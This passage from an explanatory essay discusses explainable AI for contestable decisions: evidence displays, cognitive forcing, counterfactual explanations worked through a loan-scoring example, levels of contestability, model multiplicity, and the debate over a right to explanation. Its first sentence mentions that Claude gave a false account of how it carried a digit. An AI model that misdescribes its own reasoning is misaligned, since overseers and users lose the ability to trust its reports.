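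An explanation of this kind doesn't have to be faithful. Claude's account of carrying the 1, for example, was false but still let anyone check the sum. The comment site could likewise require every removal notice to quote the rule and the words that broke it. For "Welsh choir sings tonight", a moderator would look for the insult, find none and restore the comment. For "Welsh idiots", the notice would quote "idiots" and the moderator would rightly approve the removal, without learning that the filter also reacts to "Welsh". Such notices let moderators catch wrong decisions, but a developer looking for the fault in the filter still needs a faithful explanation.

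Showing people the evidence is another way to make checking easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two source documents they could open on the same screen. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third read neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

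Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups. They relied on the documents more than on anything else. In an earlier study, participants clicked on links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time, so making the evidence easy to access probably matters.

Participants who had an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence. Without one, 83% did, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had explanations. This did not measurably harm their decisions, and some participants found the explanations useful for checking the verdict against the documents. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But a reader who stops at the explanation has to trust that it describes the documents correctly. Evidence can also mislead. Warren and colleagues had removed the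 sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

Other designs make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. One gives evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one, like the two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested. This may make readers consider that an answer could be wrong. Kim and others (2025) found that ordinary explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

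The other design, *cognitive forcing*, makes people give their own answer before they see the AI's, or makes them wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. For example, a moderator would decide whether to remove a comment before seeing the filter's score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three such designs with two ordinary kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. Cognitive forcing reduced the acceptance of wrong advice more than the explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so if a site let its moderators vote for the design they liked best, they would probably reject the one that helped them catch the most mistakes.

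## Counterfactual explanations and what it takes to contest a decision

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have produced a different output, such as "You would have got the loan if you earned 10,000 euros more a year." Applicants can understand that sentence without knowing how the lender's model works, and the lender can produce it just by running the model on different inputs. The explanation may tell an applicant what to change before applying again. Getting the original refusal overturned is harder, because the applicant has to show that the decision was wrong.

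### The loan rule

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the rule

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

where income is in units of 10,000 euros a year. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 5. One applicant earns 30,000 euros and has one missed payment on her record, so she scores 3 and the bank refuses her.

| Change to the input | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3 | refuse |
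| Earn 10,000 euros more | 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5 | approve |
| Have no missed payment | 2 × 3 − 3 × 0 = 6 | approve |

"Earn 10,000 more" and "have no missed payment" are both true counterfactual explanations of the refusal. But suppose the applicant has never missed a payment, and the bank put someone else's missed payment in her file by mistake. If the bank's letter mentions the missed payment, she will see the mistake at once. If it mentions only her income, she may spend a year looking for a better-paid job, although the bank should have approved her.

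### How a program finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to search for the smallest change that produces the other outcome. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the data, whereas their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data. It looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

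λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the actual input, f is the model and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term is large when the output is far from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

For the loan, y′ would be 5. Taken literally, the formula targets a score of exactly 5, so a search that removed the missed payment would also lower the applicant's income to 25,000 euros. For a yes-or-no decision, the program should accept any score that produces the desired decision.

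The distance d determines which change counts as smallest. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by that feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ over k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

To find the MAD of income, the bank takes the median income, calculates how much each customer's income differs from it, and takes the median of those differences. A change in a feature therefore counts as a smaller distance when that feature varies more between customers. If the MAD is 20,000 euros for income and one for missed payments, earning 10,000 euros more has a distance of ½ and removing the missed payment has a distance of 1, so the letter will mention income. If the MAD for income is only 5,000 euros, the distances are 2 and 1, and the letter will mention the missed payment. Whether the applicant learns of the mistake thus depends on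 how much other customers' incomes vary. If more than half of the customers have no missed payments, that feature's MAD is zero, and the bank has to choose a scale by hand.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data recorded race only as 0 or 1. When they allowed only those two values, the search produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the MAD distance, the search changed only the exam score and, for the Black students, race. For one student with an exam score of 28, the resulting explanation was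 that the prediction would have been average with a score of 33.5 "and you were 'white'".

### A true statement that leaves things out

If the program has run the model correctly, a counterfactual explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, because it reports the result of an intervention. It does not show what else would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Race did not appear in the white students' explanations, although the same network used race for everyone.

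They therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Even several can be useless if they describe inputs that could not occur. Image classifiers are the extreme case. A change too small for a person to see can alter the label, but it does not show which features the classifier uses in real photographs.

### Changing an input and changing a life

The loan table changes one number and keeps the other fixed, which is easy in a computer but may not be possible for the applicant. Suppose she moves to another city for a job that pays 10,000 euros more, and misses a payment during the move. Her score is now 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, lower than before. The explanation was true of the model, but following it made her position worse.

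A loan applicant whose payment really was late can meet the condition "have no missed payment" only by waiting for the entry to drop off her record. By then the bank may have changed its rule, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise in a contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a certain time.

A more elaborate method models how a person's circumstances affect one another and then recommends actions instead of altered inputs. Wachter and colleagues chose not to require this, because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain. They also point out that treating features as independent makes sense when people are checking their records for mistakes, since a clerk who mistypes an income doesn't alter anything else in the file. The simpler method is therefore better suited to finding errors than to advising people on what to do, although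 lenders mostly present counterfactuals as advice.

### Recourse and contestation

Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a favorable decision in the future, while contestation means arguing that the decision already made was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) shows that the two need different information. Recourse needs features a person can change, such as qualifications or savings. Someone contesting a decision often needs to know about features that should not have counted, such as race or age, which people mostly cannot change. Leaving out everything the applicant can't act on will make an explanation better as advice, but it will also remove much of the evidence of discrimination.

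The two also differ in how far the parties' interests agree. A bank has little reason to hide good advice from a future customer, but it may have reason to hide a mistake. Huang and Grote discuss the worry about "explanation hacking", in which an organisation chooses, from many true counterfactuals, the one that suits it best. In the loan example, the bank could always send the sentence about income without lying.

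### Four levels of error

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would oblige a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. Their lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it approves applicants whose chance of repayment is above a threshold. The model only estimates that chance, from records that may contain mistakes. Errors can enter at each stage, and the paper sorts them into four levels, from strongest to weakest.

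| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not fit the facts: the bank refused someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not fit the true chance of repayment for people with this applicant's features |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The decision would be wrong for some similar applicant |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The estimated chance is wrong for some similar applicant, even if the decision is right |

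Only an error at one of the top two levels is a reason to reverse the decision about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors reach only the bottom two, even when the applicant combines them with sound common sense.

The paper's example uses a model with one feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true chance of repayment equals x, and the bank approves anyone above 50%. The model's estimate is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x after that. The table applies this model to two similar applicants, with figures slightly different from those in the paper.

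| x | True chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | approve | refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that the bank would have approved her at 0.26. She correctly argues that two people this similar should get the same decision, so at least one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the wrong decision is the approval of the other applicant, at 0.26, so the refusal at 0.20 stands.

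LIME gives even weaker evidence. For an applicant at 0.6, it correctly shows that the model's estimated chance of repayment falls as x rises. The real chance rises, so the estimates must be wrong. At 0.55, for example, the model estimates a 90% chance when the real chance is 55%. But the model rightly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

The *Anchors* method looks for conditions under which a model's decision almost never changes. Here it might report that the model approves anyone with x between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone who knows that applicants below 0.5 should be refused can tell that the model wrongly approves those between 0.3 and 0.5. These mistakes don't affect an applicant at 0.55, because her approval is correct.

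### How far the argument holds

The Anchors example depends on choosing an applicant to whom the common-sense rule does not apply. Suppose instead that everyone agrees, correctly, that an income above some level is enough for approval, and the bank refuses an applicant who earns more than that. If her recorded income is right, the refusal is wrong at the epistemic level, and she can show this from the rule and the refusal alone, without Anchors. This supports the paper's view that explanations add little, but it contradicts the claim that sound intuitions combined with explanations reveal only nearby errors.

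A counterfactual can also become strong evidence that a rejection was wrong when the applicant knows something about the neighbouring case. If people at the approved point nearly always repay, according to the bank's own records, and the applicant doesn't differ from them in any way that matters, then her rejection must be the mistake. In practice the second condition is hard to meet. Every threshold separates some people who are almost identical, so the bank's policy may require treating them differently.

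Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately set ethical objections aside. They ask whether the bank has judged the chance of repayment correctly, and a model that uses race could still do so. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved her if she were white may have grounds to contest the refusal even if the model's estimate is perfect. The paper's pessimism about explanations therefore applies to errors of prediction, not to every reason for challenging a decision.

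### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting values, can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank could have used a different rule that predicts repayment equally well and approves applicants when 3 × income − 4 × missed payments is at least 5. The applicant scores 3 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 5 under that rule, so the bank would have approved her.

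Freiesleben and colleagues turn such disagreement into a minimum error rate. Suppose that 70 of 100 equally good models refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. If approval is correct, 70 of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random from the hundred therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

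The 30% is the chance of error before the bank picks its model, not the chance that a refusal the applicant has already received is wrong. If refusal is correct, all 70 models that refuse her are right, and the 30 that would have approved her are wrong. The disagreement does show that the data did not settle her case and that an arbitrary choice may have decided it. That is a good reason for a person to look at the application, but a weaker reason to approve it.

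The theorem also assumes that the recorded data are correct. If all 100 models use a record that wrongly shows a missed payment, they may all refuse her. The guaranteed minimum would then be zero, even though the decision is wrong.

**Wrong data.** The applicant has a much stronger case if she can prove that an entry is false and that correcting it reverses the decision. A bank statement can prove that she paid on time, and running the rule again with the corrected entry gives a score of 6. If she earned only 10,000 euros, the correction would raise her score from −1 to 2, and the bank would still refuse her.

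This argument assumes the model is correct, which nobody can prove. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that a bank could reject the corrected score only by questioning the model it relies on. That is a fair reply to the bank, but it doesn't show that the applicant will repay.

The paper recommends giving applicants "what-if" access, which would let them submit a limited number of altered inputs and see whether an error affected the decision. Each result is itself a counterfactual, but for a change the applicant chose, although the paper presents this access as going beyond standard explanations. If an applicant learns that she would have been approved with no missed payment, she can overturn the refusal by proving that she never missed one.

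A person can contest a decision by presenting evidence that the model did not use. The decision can be right given the model's features but wrong given everything known about the person. For example, a student flagged by a cheating detector might produce dated drafts of the essay, which a teacher can read but the detector cannot take as input.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of evidence with a theorem that extra features never increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the model calculates the chances perfectly. As stated, the theorem holds only when the threshold is 50%. Suppose a bank requires more than a 90% chance of repayment and has 100 applicants who look identical to it, 94 of whom would repay. It approves them all and makes 6 mistakes. A new document then divides them into 50 who are certain to repay and 50 with an 88% chance. The bank now refuses the second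 group, including 44 people who would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 6 to 44.

The bank is still better off by its own standards. A threshold of 90% makes sense only if a bad loan costs nine times as much as turning away a good customer. If each wrong refusal costs 1 unit, the six bad loans cost 54 and the 44 wrong refusals cost 44. The theorem therefore holds if we add up the costs of mistakes instead of counting them. The example also shows that more evidence can turn an approval into a refusal.

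Applicants also choose what to submit, whereas the theorem assumes that the bank has the same extra information about everyone. A reviewer has to allow for the documents an applicant left out. The bank has no model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant must explain why that evidence makes repayment more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the result is often a negotiation.

### Which failures a counterfactual reveals

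Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because they require less evidence. They distinguish an *overturn standard*, which requires enough evidence to reverse a decision, from a *triggering standard*, which requires enough to have it reviewed. They use the triggering standard, which a sign of error in a similar case may well meet. Freiesleben and colleagues have the overturn standard in mind, so the two groups disagree much less than they seem to.

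Counterfactuals help most in cases of discrimination. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a rejected job applicant, Kenji, would have got the job with another year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change, but they argue that he should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race. "Smallest" depends on a debatable measure of distance, and race should not have affected the decision at all.

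Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A woman who is not white might be told truthfully that she would still have been rejected if she were white, and also if she were a man, even though she would have been hired if she were a white man. Changing one feature at a time would not reveal that her race and sex affected the decision. Testing every combination of changes takes three counterfactuals for two such features and 1,023 for ten.

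Kyle Behm would have needed more than a counterfactual explanation to contest his job rejections. He applied for several low-skilled service jobs, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. He learned from a friend that he had got the lowest rating. Behm had bipolar disorder, which had not led to complaints in earlier jobs. He would have needed to show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would also have had to show that his condition lowered the result and did not matter for the work.

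In Huang and Grote's second type of failure, a pattern that holds in general doesn't fit a particular person. They imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model would have rated his risk as low if he ate meat, presumably because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual explanation doesn't apply to him. He could use this to ask for a review, but it wouldn't prove the rating wrong, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness. He also needs medical knowledge to see why the counterfactual is suspicious.

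Counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for catching plain mistakes in the data. Aisha, another of their examples, is refused a mortgage because the bank has recorded too high a ratio of debt to income. She will notice the error only if the bank happens to send a counterfactual about that ratio and her true ratio is already below the figure it gives. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

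### Letting people ask their own questions

Since no single counterfactual fits every complaint, Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model several times with changes they choose. Behm could change his test result in one query and his race in the next. This makes it harder for an organisation to send only the explanations that suit it, and it lets people use facts that only they may know.

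Queries have to be limited because the answers can reveal the model or information about other people. If the bank returned scores, three queries would be enough to work out the loan rule. No income and no missed payments gives 0, an income of 10,000 euros with no missed payments gives 2, and one missed payment with no income gives −3. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less per query, but it would also give the applicant less information.

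People who can make only a few queries can easily waste them. Suppose the bank had wrongly recorded two missed payments instead of one, giving the applicant a score of 0. If she tests removing one, her score rises to 3 and she is still refused, so she might conclude that missed payments are not the problem. Removing both would raise it to 6. Huang and Grote suggest offering case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier complaints, and so can choose useful queries, much as a doctor knows which questions to ask a patient with a headache. They admit that this makes counterfactuals much more expensive than their supporters had hoped.

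### The dispute over a right to explanation

Some philosophers doubt that people have a general right to these explanations. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2024) starts from people's reasons for wanting them. People want to check that a decision was fair, keep some control over their lives, and judge whether a system harms society. Often they need to know why a factor counts, not just that it does. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long borrowing history, it matters whether such a history is a sign of responsible borrowing or merely of wealth.

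Taylor raises three difficulties with a right to an explanation. It may be impossible to identify the factors that made a difference in a very complex system. An automated system has no reasons of its own, so asking it to justify itself is like asking a cloud why it rained. The right would also demand far more openness than anyone required of bank managers. Taylor would therefore judge automated systems by their outcomes. On this view, a system that consistently favours the rich warrants action even if nobody can explain its individual decisions. Karlan and Kugelberg are also sceptical. According to MINT Research's summary (2025) of their paper *No right to an explanation*, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

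*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022), an earlier defence of the right, answers most of this. It bases the right on *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to represent their interests, plan around the rules and correct mistakes in institutions they cannot avoid. For this they need to know the rules in general terms and the organisation's reasons for thinking them appropriate, but not the model's internal workings. It does not matter that the software has no reasons, because they have to come from the bank, whose staff can give them.

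Her example of how general rules can help is an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. In fact, they earned $2,000 a fortnight while working and may have been fully entitled to benefits for the rest of the year. Once the method was public, people could see why their debt notices were wrong without needing an explanation of each one.

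On cost, Vredenburgh points out that several areas of law already require organisations to give reasons. She would also provide free experts, because most people cannot use even a good explanation on their own. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, saw the significance of the test result and filed a complaint, but most applicants have no lawyer in the family. She thinks the right to explanation should rule out a system that imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements if people can't find out how to comply with its rules.

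Her answer is weakest for complex models. She suggests describing them with a surrogate model, but a surrogate can leave out the rule that affected the person complaining, as "remove insults" left out "Welsh". She acknowledges that simple descriptions can mislead, and allows less precise ones mainly where a system distributes benefits rather than harms.

Taylor's first difficulty is less serious for individual decisions than it sounds, because a counterfactual search can find factors that made a difference without looking inside the model. The point about reasons is stronger, since no search can show why a missed payment should lower a score by three points. But judging outcomes can miss individual errors. One false entry in one applicant's file has no visible effect on statistics about thousands of loans, so an audit could find the bank's system fair even though her refusal was wrong. Taylor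 concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

### What a reviewer needs in the file

Someone reviewing a refusal needs evidence about the case as well as an explanation of the model. The loan file should contain the following.

| In the file | What it allows the reviewer to do |
|---|---|
| Every input the model used, with its source and date | Compare the record with the applicant's documents |
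| The model version, the score and the threshold | Reproduce the original decision |
| The score with each disputed entry corrected, alone and together | See whether the errors changed the decision |
| The decisions of equally good models, if the bank has them | See whether the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice |
| The applicant's further evidence, and why it matters for repayment | Consider facts for which the model has no input |
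| The bank's reasons for using each disputed feature | Judge whether the feature should count at all |

The kind of review determines how much of this the reviewer can use. Wachter and colleagues describe reviews in which a person ignores the model and decides afresh, considers the model's assessment when deciding, or checks the data and lets the model decide again. The last kind is enough for the false missed payment. The reviewer compares the entry with the bank statement, deletes the entry, and reruns the model, which gives a score of 6.

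Now suppose the payment really was late because the bank's own payment system had failed. The entry is accurate, and running the model again gives a score of 3, because the rule has no input for who caused the delay. To change this decision, the reviewer needs a record of the failure in the file and the authority to approve a loan that the rule refuses.
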